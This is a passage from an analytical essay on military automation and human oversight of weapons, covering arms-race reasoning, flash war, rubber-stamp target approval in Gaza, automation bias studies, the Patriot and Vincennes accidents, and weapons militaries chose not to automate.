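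His central example is the aircraft carrier. Britain's navy invented it in 1918, but because that navy was the world's best with battleships, it used the carrier's aircraft mainly to find targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield. The Soviet Union later tried for decades to learn carrier warfare and failed, although it was widely known by then that carriers worked.

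The same reasoning predicts that armed forces will first adopt the kinds of automation that don't threaten powerful groups within them. Software that sorts drone video, like the early Project Maven, threatens no such group, but a drone that replaces fighter pilots threatens the people who run an air force. Horowitz blames bureaucratic politics for the United States' decision not to develop the X-47B further, an experimental drone that could take off from an aircraft carrier and land on it without a pilot. The heavy use of Maven in the war with Iran, where people still approved the strikes, fits his prediction.

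Scharre likewise thinks that states compete more in adopting technology than in spending on it or inventing it. In the interview with Rodriguez, he said that in most tactical revolutions, working out how to use a tank or an aeroplane mattered more than having it first or having the best one. Software strengthens his point. A trained program needs far less computing power to run than to create, so rivals can copy it more easily than they can copy an aircraft carrier, but they still have to retrain and reorganise the people who work with it.

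This argument is more about when armed forces will automate than whether they will. Britain did eventually use its carriers as airfields. Scharre himself says that what works on the battlefield will ultimately decide the matter, and that armed forces rarely know what works until they fight. Until then, the difficulty of changing can be enough to keep people involved in an army's decisions.

### The reasoning in official texts

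American officials now use Work's reasoning in their plans. In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. A later phase focused on defence against small drones, and the Pentagon then moved the effort into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. In Replicator's case, competition mainly pushed the United States to buy drones in quantity, and such drones can steer themselves while a person still chooses the target.

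Defence secretary Pete Hegseth argued for haste more openly when he ordered the armed forces to integrate AI into various systems. He called military AI a race in which "speed wins", according to Lawfare, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", which means machines that do not quite do what people intend. His answer to Work's question was to accept worse decisions to avoid being late.

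The targeting doctrine of April 2026 comes closest to the automation principle. The Joint Staff, which serves the most senior US officers, added a chapter on the future of targeting. According to Bloomberg, the chapter describes a move away from systems in which a person starts each action and towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used here, people would go from being in the loop to being on it. The prediction about completely autonomous systems, quoted in the previous section, is based on both the speed of war and "our adversaries' own advances in AI".

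Both reasons depend on what others do, and the text describes a possible future. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The text is therefore poor evidence that American forces have removed people from these decisions. It is better evidence of intentions, because officers can learn from it in advance which circumstances would justify doing so. A rival that learns of it may conclude that the United States is preparing to remove people from these decisions.

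Chinese and Russian statements show the same fear of falling behind. In its 2017 national AI strategy, China called AI a "major strategic opportunity" and set out to gain a first-mover advantage. In its 2019 defence white paper, it wrote that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon and that its armed forces still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

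Valery Gerasimov, Russia's chief of the general staff, was more specific, forecasting that a fully robotic unit able to fight on its own might soon exist. Americans know the remark partly because Work read it to an audience, as Inverse's *The Pentagon Is Worried About Killer Robots From China and Russia* recounts. About a decade later, most drones in Ukraine still had human pilots. None of these Chinese or Russian statements commits a government to removing people from decisions to use force. Each side's evidence that a race is under way comes partly from the other side's statements about one.

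### Is there a race?

There is no AI arms race by the usual academic definition. Scharre uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's test, which requires two or more rivals to raise military spending by more than 10% a year, instead of the normal 4 to 5%. The United States spent about $5 billion on military AI research in 2020, some 0.7% of its defence budget. In late 2025, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1%.

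This disproves less than it seems to, because Wallace's test concerns the whole military budget and AI is a small part of it. Starting from 0.7% of the budget, AI spending could double every year for three years without adding as much as 3% to the original budget in any one year. A government can also automate decisions with little spending, by installing new software on weapons it already owns. The 1% figure predates the war with Iran.

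Other measures do not settle the matter. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, lists research spending, manufacturing capacity, business adoption and deployed military systems as possible measures, and finds mixed results that point to an American lead. An official can pick whichever measure makes his country look behind. None shows how far a rival has handed decisions about force to machines, which was Work's question.

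American officials have often relied on assumptions about their rivals' character rather than on evidence. Work expected authoritarian governments to favour autonomous weapons because they distrust people who think for themselves. In 2016, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, Frank Kendall, expected some adversaries to worry less about killing civilians and said that such adversaries "make decisions more quickly", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pentagon is worrying about Terminator coming true. Seriously*. These guesses may be right, but a ruler who distrusts his own officers could also distrust software that they install and that a foreign enemy might hack.

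A mistaken belief about a rival can start an arms race. Americans feared a "missile gap" in the late 1950s and built missiles to close it, although the Soviet Union turned out to be behind. In the stag hunt above, an official who announces that the race has begun lowers each side's estimate of the probability that the other will hold back, and if those estimates fall below two-thirds, both sides automate. For this reason, Scharre advises governments to stop talking about an AI arms race.

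He is more worried that states will rush machines into service. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, whose testers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members in April 2000. The rush came from a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the case shows that skipping tests can be deadly but not how often competition leads states to skip them. It also shows that a slow bureaucracy doesn't prevent rushed testing, since the armed forces can work on a programme for decades and still hurry the part that matters for safety.

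### Flash war

If both sides automate, their machines will react to each other in ways nobody can fully test in advance. Fast, unintended escalation that begins this way is called "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%.

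The two US regulators that investigated traced much of the fall to a loop between programs:

1. An investment company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It sold in proportion to recent trading volume and took no account of price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon passed them back and forth among themselves.
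3. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster.
4. Other buyers withdrew, and the price collapsed.
5. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The price then steadied and began to recover.

Economists have disputed how much that one program contributed to the crash, and prosecutors later charged a London trader who had placed large orders he meant to cancel. Nobody had decided to crash the market. Each program followed a rule that looked reasonable to its owner, but the programs were dangerous in combination, and a trader placing false orders could make the danger worse.

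Automated forces could form a similar loop. Suppose country A's system responds to each attack with one 1.5 times as large, to deter the next, and country B's responds with one 0.8 times as large, to calm things down. Each full exchange multiplies the size of the attacks by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so after ten exchanges they are about six times as large. If A's system used 1.1 instead, the product would be 0.88 and the attacks would shrink. Whether the attacks grow depends on both numbers, and each country knows only its own.

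Speed removes the chance to alter that product, though it does not itself change it. If officers take two hours to approve each reply, ten exchanges of one reply per side last 40 hours, and the two governments have time to telephone each other. If machines reply within three seconds, the same ten exchanges take one minute. Scharre describes the result as a problem of command, in which a government's forces act faster than the government can decide.

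Such a war would not require very advanced machines; the programs of 2010 were also simple by today's standards. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can lose control through AI far less capable than a superintelligence, and that losing it at a low level need not mean losing it higher up. If machines fought for a minute over two patrol boats, the governments would have lost control of that clash, but they could still refuse to treat it as a war. Flash war is still a hypothesis, since no known war has escalated in this way and the automatic defences in service have rarely fought in their automatic modes. The risk grows if the systems that respond can also attack targets far from the first clash, and it is greatest if they are linked to nuclear forces.

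### Why wars have no circuit breakers

After the 2010 flash crash, regulators extended the use of circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading when a price moves too fast. Circuit breakers work because regulators can impose them on every trader at once and trades pass through exchanges that can stop them. Exchanges can also undo damage, as they did in 2010 when they cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Two warring states have no authority above them and no shared system that could halt their weapons, and nobody can reverse a missile strike. Traders also lose little by pausing because everyone pauses together, but a military that pauses alone lets its enemy attack unopposed.

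Scharre told Rodriguez that he knew of no good way to call a timeout in war or set a speed limit on it. More modestly, he wants states to test their systems thoroughly and design them so that commanders keep effective control. He also wants them to tell rivals about their testing and agree on codes of conduct or other confidence-building measures. Visible spending on safety would be more convincing than talk, because a state that only pretended to care would be less willing to pay.

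These measures make a loop less likely to begin, but they cannot stop one that has begun. A hotline between governments, like the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, would be too slow to prevent the first minutes of fighting, though it could help end the fighting after that. Any faster safeguard has to be built into the weapons. A state can limit how much ammunition a system may use, how far it may shoot and how long it stays active before a person must renew its permission. A state can set these limits without a treaty, although the talks on autonomous weapons could make them mutual.

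How much a state loses by accepting a limit that its rival rejects depends on what the machine is for. A ship that stopped shooting at incoming missiles for 30 seconds might sink, so its close defence cannot pause. Return fire against the launch site can usually wait for an officer's decision, and then one half of the loop is no longer automatic. In the example above, this would slow the exchange to the speed of the slower side. A government will accept that delay if it expects its launchers to survive the next few minutes. Otherwise, it will be tempted to automate the return fire.

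## How human approval can become a formality

Waiting for an officer to decide takes time, and a force gains nothing by waiting if the officer approves whatever the machine proposes. A decision can pass to a machine this way without anyone choosing to automate it. The rules still require a person's approval, but the person who gives it lacks the time, information or standing to refuse.

An officer who has to approve a target every minute cannot read the intelligence behind it. If he had a whole day, he would still learn little from a screen that showed only a score and an address. Even with enough time and information, he may approve the target because his commander wants more strikes and asks him to justify only refusals.

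According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, human reviewers add little unless they redo the machine's work, in which case the machine saves little. Its example of review that adds little comes from Microsoft, which reportedly had engineers in China maintain American government cloud systems. The company hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the engineers' changes, which the escorts often didn't understand.

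Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so the dilemma is less strict than it sounds. For example, software might search millions of phone records to link a man to a militant group, and an analyst might then need only ten minutes to discover that the phone now belongs to his cousin. Human review is useful when such a check exists and the analyst has the time and access to do it.

The number of targets reviewers reject does not show how well they catch errors. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 50 at random catches about five errors, and about 10% of the remaining targets are still wrong. If another reviewer also rejects 50, but 45 of those are errors, the share falls to about 6%.

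### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The best-known dispute about such approvals concerns Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Israeli military's Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes targets such as tunnels, rockets and buildings. Its Lavender system scores people by how likely they are to belong to a militant group. A person's score could rise if he was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed phones.

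Much of what outsiders know comes from a Washington Post investigation of December 2024, which the NZ Herald reprinted. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, had said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the Gospel produced 100 a day. On 2 November 2023, the army announced that the system had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

The most serious claims about Lavender appeared in April 2024 in a report by Yuval Abraham for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. His sources, unnamed intelligence officers, said the list once held as many as 37,000 names. One said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man (Longreads, *Lavender*, 2024). Fortune (2024) repeated the main claims but could not verify them.

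The army denied that it uses AI to identify militants and called Lavender "simply a database", according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. An Israeli intelligence official later told the Post that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. That is consistent with the account of Abraham's sources, who said that officers signed off but barely checked the recommendations.

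The Post's own findings support part of his account. Vetting took from three minutes to five hours, which suggests that 20 seconds was not the general rule. But two people said that at the start of the war, the army cut the human intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without any confirmation. Another source said that at times the only check was whether the target was male.

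In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the Post when they call the account of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect", which is a stronger claim than the Post's evidence supports. They also argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If so, people did decide how much checking a whole class of targets deserved, but the officers who approved individual names had little left to decide.

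The Post reported that senior commanders also weren't told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. As for standing, a soldier quoted in *Kill Lists*, in the London Review of Books, said that when the war started, his surveillance unit began producing target lists because its commander "felt he needed to show some kind of success". An analyst in such a unit would have found it hard to keep rejecting targets.

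### How much time review would have taken

At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours, to review. At 30 minutes each, they take 18,500 hours.

| Time per name | Total | For each of 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 2 hours |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 18.5 hours |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 185 hours |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 1,850 hours |

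The half-hour review would have been possible even in wartime. The Israeli target centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock, according to the Post. If 100 of them had each reviewed names for ten hours a day, they would have finished in less than three weeks. The real delay would have been longer because they also had other targets to vet. Even so, the lack of time came largely from the pace commanders wanted.

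Rushed approval is more dangerous when the list contains many errors. Fortune reported that, according to Abraham's sources, the army knew Lavender was only about 90% accurate. If that means nine in ten people on the list were militants, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not. Checking that a target was male could not have saved any of the men listed by mistake.

### Trusting machines too much or too little

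Even when people have time to check a machine's output, they may accept it without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. It can lead them to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how roughly 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, used advice in a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong, and in some rounds they received none.

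Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among those with a little more background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge makes them more discerning. But changing an answer is a sign of bias only when the advice is wrong, so these rates measure reliance on AI and are only indirect evidence of overreliance.

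In the 2026 study, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin looked at good and bad advice separately. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

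| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated share of trials where it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow bad advice, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance. Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. That row probably exaggerates distrust, because it seems to include trials in which the advice matched the person's first answer and there was nothing to change. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, one would expect about 1,560 trials with AI advice in total, close to the 1,592 counted in the study.

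The study also cannot show that military training made the cadets more careful. They knew more about AI than the public did, scored higher in practice rounds, and took the survey three years later. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for AI background and practice scores, but cadets may differ from other students in ways the survey did not measure.

Combat differs from both surveys in ways that could make bias worse. Misidentifying an aircraft in a survey kills nobody, no commander is waiting for the answer, and ten rounds are less tiring than a night of approving targets. The design could not detect errors of omission. The advice was wrong about half the time, while an army would buy only software that was usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy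 varied. Better targeting software could therefore make reviewers less likely to catch the errors that remain.

### Patriot and Vincennes

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares two air-defence systems with similar automatic modes, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis. The Army taught its crews to favour the system's decisions, while the Navy taught its crews to favour their own. Both systems have shot down aircraft they should not have.

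In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes the Army's mistake of relying on Patriot's automatic mode. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, had warned against doing so. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and the computer is more likely to misidentify what it detects. But the Army came to trust Patriot after it fired automatically at Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

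During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and later a US Navy F-18, killing three people. The second accident happened after the Army had tried to put a person back into the decision:

1. After the loss of the Tornado, batteries kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. The computers stayed in automatic mode.
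2. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile.
3. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare to fire.
4. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired by itself and destroyed the F-18.

The officer did not know, or did not remember, that his order would release the missile. The procedure formally included a second look, but it was not useful without that knowledge. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the engagement. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

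The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite kind of mistake on 3 July 1988. While fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf, they shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly tracked the airliner climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. They were under extreme stress. They had received intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

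Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion. The label fits poorly if the crew misread the data, because a person has to understand a machine's output to distrust it. A screen can display correct data in a way that is easy to misread in battle. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that officials' and contractors' software choices were central to both the Patriot and the Vincennes accidents, though he does not deny that people made errors.

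The proposed fixes addressed this problem as well as the crews. The Navy's inquiry into the Vincennes recommended showing altitude on Aegis's large screens, where commanders could see it for themselves. After the Patriot accidents, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticized the system's operating philosophy, displays and software, and called for more operator control. The Army also ordered a review in 2004, requested by a general who worried about crews' "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. That attitude was harder to change than a display, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army still did not fully understand why Safeguard's level of automation was wrong for Patriot.

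### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The same general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained why this is so hard in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which tend to be the hardest cases.
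2. The operator must also watch the machine for faults, but people cannot pay close attention for long when almost nothing happens.
3. Skills fade without practice. An operator who takes over only in emergencies gets little practice, yet emergencies demand more skill than routine work.
4. Engineers install the machine because it decides better or faster than the operator, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens. He can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

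Operators of the most reliable machines may need the most expensive training, because they learn so little on the job. Suppose an officer reviews 30 proposed targets a day. If 1% are wrong, he sees an error about every three days. If the software improves and only 0.1% are wrong, he sees one about once a month. He then gets less practice at recognising errors and has more reason to expect none.

Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, is often cited as an example of lost skill. Ice caused the aircraft's speed readings to disagree, the autopilot shut off, and the crew put the plane into a stall and failed to recognise it. CSET notes concern that automation had eroded pilots' skills, but also describes a flood of alerts that made the situation very hard to understand. The crash fits Bainbridge's argument, but it doesn't prove that lost skill was the cause.

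Organisations can lose skills too. Israel's signals intelligence unit cut Arabic specialists as it hired more engineers, according to the Post, and an internal audit found that some of its software failed to interpret Arabic slang. An engineer who doesn't speak Arabic would struggle to notice such an error, even with plenty of time to review it.

The best reply to Bainbridge is that fading skills do no harm where people no longer need to step in. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies the aircraft more safely. This is a good reason to remove people from short, well-tested tasks, but a weaker reason to remove them from targeting, which, unlike a catapult launch, can involve an enemy trying to fool the computer and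 civilians it must recognise.

### Making approval real

Training has the most direct experimental support of the remedies, but that support is limited. In the 2026 study, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% when it described it as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn argues that armed forces may manage automation bias better than companies because they control how their people train and work. But the Army had the same control over its Patriot crews and used it to teach them to trust the machine, and training can't help an officer who has only 20 seconds to decide.

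A limit on approvals per hour would give reviewers more time for each target. If each reviewer could approve no more than two targets an hour, the Gospel's 100 targets a day would need 50 hours of review. Seven people on eight-hour shifts could do that, which is a small staff for an air force preparing to bomb 100 places. The limit would be hard to keep in a war. Israel relaxed its rule on human sources just as demand for targets rose. A limit would be more likely to last if the software enforced it and only a commander outside the targeting unit could lift it.

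Extra time doesn't help reviewers who can see only the faulty record the software used, which is why several layers of review failed to save the school in Minab. Reviewers need a source the software did not use, or the right to ask for one. Armies could test whether review works by adding known false targets to the queue, as airports test screeners by adding images of fake weapons to luggage scans. Catching 70% of the planted errors would show that the reviewers' approval is worth having, while catching 2% would show that the machine is making the decisions. The test would also give reviewers practice at spotting errors, which they rarely get in real work.

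*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. It therefore calls for certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. The F-18 accident supports this argument. Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few chances to intervene, and the standby rule was an improvised addition that its users misunderstood.

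### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) makes a more radical proposal, that people no longer approve each action. It argues that the usual standard, meaningful human control, assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage them in detail. Under the proposal, officers would command machines roughly as they command subordinates. The model is mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army, in which a commander explains an operation's purpose, sets limits and acceptable risks, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve that purpose.

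Under this model, an officer might order a group of drones to stop armoured vehicles from crossing a river before dawn, forbid attacks within a kilometre of a village, and watch the results. He would make fewer decisions but could think each one through. It would also be clear that he had delegated the individual attacks, whereas an officer who approves a target every 20 seconds takes responsibility for choices he has not really made.

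The comparison between machines and human subordinates is weakest where mission command depends on understanding. A lieutenant who finds refugees on the river crossing can see that the order no longer serves its purpose and hold fire, even if nobody mentioned them. A gun crew told to get ready knows to wait for the order to fire, but the Patriot system in automatic mode launched a missile. Hepworth and colleagues accept that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts.

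Command is therefore a reasonable model when commanders can state the limits in advance and tests show that the machine stays within them, as in defending a ship in an area clear of civilian aircraft. No army can list all the limits in advance for attacks on people, so an officer with enough time and an independent source of information is still the better safeguard, even though he slows the attack.

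## Why armed forces have sometimes declined to automate

Armies can automate gradually without ever deciding to, but they have also chosen to keep a person in a task that an available machine could do. These choices test the automation principle more directly than any forecast. Rejecting a machine that fails its tests is not evidence against the principle, which covers only tasks that can be automated.

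### The anti-ship Tomahawk

In 1982, the US Navy began to deploy the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), which could pick which ship to attack. It carried a 1,000-pound warhead several hundred miles, well beyond the range of the firing ship's sensors. A crew launched it towards an area where a helicopter or patrol aircraft had seen a Soviet ship. There, according to the directory entry *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, it flew a winding search pattern, scanning for enemy radar emissions and using its own radar to lock on to a ship. Scharre calls TASM the first operational fully autonomous weapon in *Army of None* (2018). The Navy never fired it in combat and retired it in 1994.

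Bryan McGrath, a retired officer who trained on TASM in the 1980s, told Scharre that it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". The target could move while the missile was in the air, and the missile could not reliably distinguish an enemy warship from a merchant ship in its path.

Both problems grow quickly with distance. A missile flying at 500 miles an hour covers 50 miles in six minutes. In that time, a ship moving at 35 miles an hour can travel 3.5 miles in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 38 square miles. Over 250 miles, the flight takes half an hour and the circle grows to about 960 square miles. If there is one merchant ship for every 500 square miles of sea, the smaller circle will usually contain no merchant ships and the larger one about two.

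McGrath thought commanders might have accepted that risk in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but were unlikely to get permission to fire in any lesser conflict. He also had few of these expensive missiles and did not want to waste one on empty sea when he might have to fight the next day.

The U.S. Naval Institute likewise explains that the fleet could not identify and target ships at such distances at the time. Filipoff, in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 2*, calls such arguments ill-conceived. He argues that even if the Navy could not use TASM's full range, it could have used more than the 70 nautical miles of the Harpoon, the anti-ship missile it kept. He suspects that the real cause was a doctrine that relied on aircraft carriers to sink enemy ships. He may be right that the Navy should have kept a long-range missile, but his argument does not resolve McGrath's worry about merchant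 ships, which became more serious once the Soviet Union collapsed and all-out war at sea seemed unlikely.

After turning its TASMs into land-attack missiles, the Navy decided it needed a long-range anti-ship weapon after all, but it has not gone back to letting the missile choose the ship. In 2012, it announced plans for a new anti-ship Tomahawk, which *BGM-109 Tomahawk Block IV* describes as semi-autonomous. The newer Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile can fly up to 500 nautical miles. Far more of the flight is automatic than in 1982, but a person still picks the target. In a video by its maker, Lockheed Martin, a sailor launches the missile at a particular enemy cruiser. When jamming cuts the missile off, it finds its own way around threats, detects five objects near the expected position and identifies the cruiser.

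### A munition that hunted tanks

The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was a small flying munition that searched for vehicles with a laser radar. The US Air Force and Lockheed Martin began developing it in the 1990s, and *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS* dates its first flights to 1997. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a test in Florida in which it flew more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes while searching for, identifying and reporting targets. Lockheed Martin counted five successful flights, one of them with a live warhead.

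The Pentagon cancelled LOCAAS before it entered service. The reasons are less well documented than those for TASM's retirement, so the cancellation is weaker evidence of what armed forces will refuse. *Army of None* points out that tanks are harder to find than air-defence radars because they do not reveal their position by transmitting. The five successes are also weak evidence of reliability, for the same reason as the five wins in AlphaDogfight. The Florida test had an operator in the loop, which suggests that someone wanted a person to be able to control the attack, but does not show that this concern ended the programme.

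The Pentagon did buy another weapon that picked out individual vehicles. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an air-dropped bomb, scattered 40 small discs over several acres. Each disc scanned the ground with laser and infrared sensors and fired a metal slug at any vehicle it detected. But a disc could search for only a few seconds, so the bomb was useful only if the aircrew already knew that a group of tanks was there. LOCAAS could search a wide area for many minutes, during which many more vehicles could enter without the crew's knowledge.

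The decision against LOCAAS has been partly reversed in later weapons. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the Army was developing a system to help tanks pick and aim at targets, and a missile that could pick out vehicles without human approval. But that missile flies only a few miles, so its crew should usually know what is in front of it. Ukrainian drones with target lock can follow a moving vehicle, but a pilot normally marks it first.

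### Vietnam and the automated battlefield

In October 1969, General William Westmoreland, the US Army's chief of staff, predicted that forces would use data links, computers and automated fire control to locate, track and target their enemies almost instantly. He said in *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future* that "no more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield". He was confident that Americans would welcome machines that replaced men "wherever possible".

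He based this on what he had seen in Vietnam, where he had commanded American forces. Under a programme called Igloo White, aircraft dropped sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos. The sensors picked up sounds and vibrations, and a centre in Thailand used the signals to direct air strikes.

The system could detect movement but often could not identify who was moving. Senator William Proxmire complained in 1970 that the sensors could not distinguish soldiers from women and children. At a Senate hearing that November, a general conceded that he could identify an enemy only if a microphone picked up voices and the conversation gave them away. Otherwise, commanders had to rely on their judgment and what they knew about where friendly troops were. An officer at the hearing admitted that false alarms had been a problem and said the military now called them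 "non targetable activations". These exchanges come from a hostile article in the Oregon Daily Emerald (1972), but military officers made the admissions themselves.

Figures for the cost also varied. Proxmire put it at more than $2 billion. The chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee said it was no more than $1.685 billion, but a Senate subcommittee found that Congress had set aside $3.25 billion. The components were spread across budgets and dozens of contractors, and there was no original estimate to compare the costs with.

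Igloo White is a poor example of declining to automate, because the United States tried hard to make it work and ended it only as it left the war. The idea also outlasted the program. The US Border Patrol received sensors of the same kind, and Barrett-Taylor and Wilde write that by the end of the Cold War, NATO had built a large system for surveying and digitally representing the battlefield, despite inconclusive evidence that such targeting worked.

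Westmoreland's ten-year deadline passed in 1979 without an automated battlefield, but his forecast was more modest than its reputation. He wanted decision support, a system that "materially assists the tactical commander in making sound and timely decisions". About half a century later, planning software such as Maven comes close to what he described, and officers still approve the targets.

### The fourth man in the tank

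The Soviet Union fielded a tank with an automatic loader, the T-64, in the 1960s. France, Japan and South Korea later adopted automatic loaders. In the American M1 Abrams, in service since the early 1980s, a fourth crew member still loads each shell by hand.

Loading a tank's gun is a good test of the wider principle because machines can clearly do it, although it is not a decision to use force. The US Army tested automatic loaders in experimental tanks and fielded one in the Stryker Mobile Gun System, a wheeled vehicle. In 2021 it decided to retire the vehicle, partly because of problems with the loader.

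A trained loader can ready a shell in about six seconds, roughly as fast as the automatic loader in many Soviet tanks, although he gets tired and has more trouble on rough ground. He also helps to repair tracks, watches for threats and stands guard, which an automatic loader cannot do. If one person must stay awake through an eight-hour night, a crew of four can take two-hour turns, while a crew of three needs turns of two hours and 40 minutes. Critics also blame automatic loaders for a danger that comes from the layout of Soviet tanks that store ammunition beneath the crew, where a hit can blow the turret off. The French Leclerc keeps its automatic loader's shells in a separate compartment.

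The main argument for an automatic loader is that a smaller crew needs less space under armour, so the tank can be lighter. This argument has gained ground as the Abrams has grown heavier. An automatic loader also saves one soldier per tank. A demonstration model in 2022 had an automatic loader and a crew of three, and the Army plans the same for the next version of the tank. If it goes ahead, the United States will have adopted the automatic loader about 60 years after the Soviet Union did.

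### Which reasons better technology removes

| Reason for refusing | Where it mattered | Does better technology remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable identification | TASM, Igloo White, probably LOCAAS | For warships and tanks, increasingly. For people, often not |
| Cost | TASM, Igloo White | Partly, through cheap or reusable weapons |
| Loss of flexibility | Tank loaders | Only if machines or other people take over the rest of the job |
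| Commanders' wish for control | TASM | Yes, but often by keeping a person in the decision |
| Professional resistance | Combat drones | Not by itself |

Identification is improving fastest for objects that civilians do not own. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a naval exercise in which onboard computers processed images of more than 20 classes of ship at once to help the Navy train targeting software faster. An autonomous system also sank a retired American warship, the former USS Simpson. But everyone involved knew it was the target, so the sinking did not test whether software would spare a merchant ship.

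McGrath's worry about wasting a missile matters less with a drone that can fly home if it finds no target. Scharre argues in *Army of None* that this reusability could make commanders much more willing to launch a weapon without a known target. But *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* warns that military automation can produce unmanageable administrative complexity, because somebody has to maintain the data and procedures it depends on.

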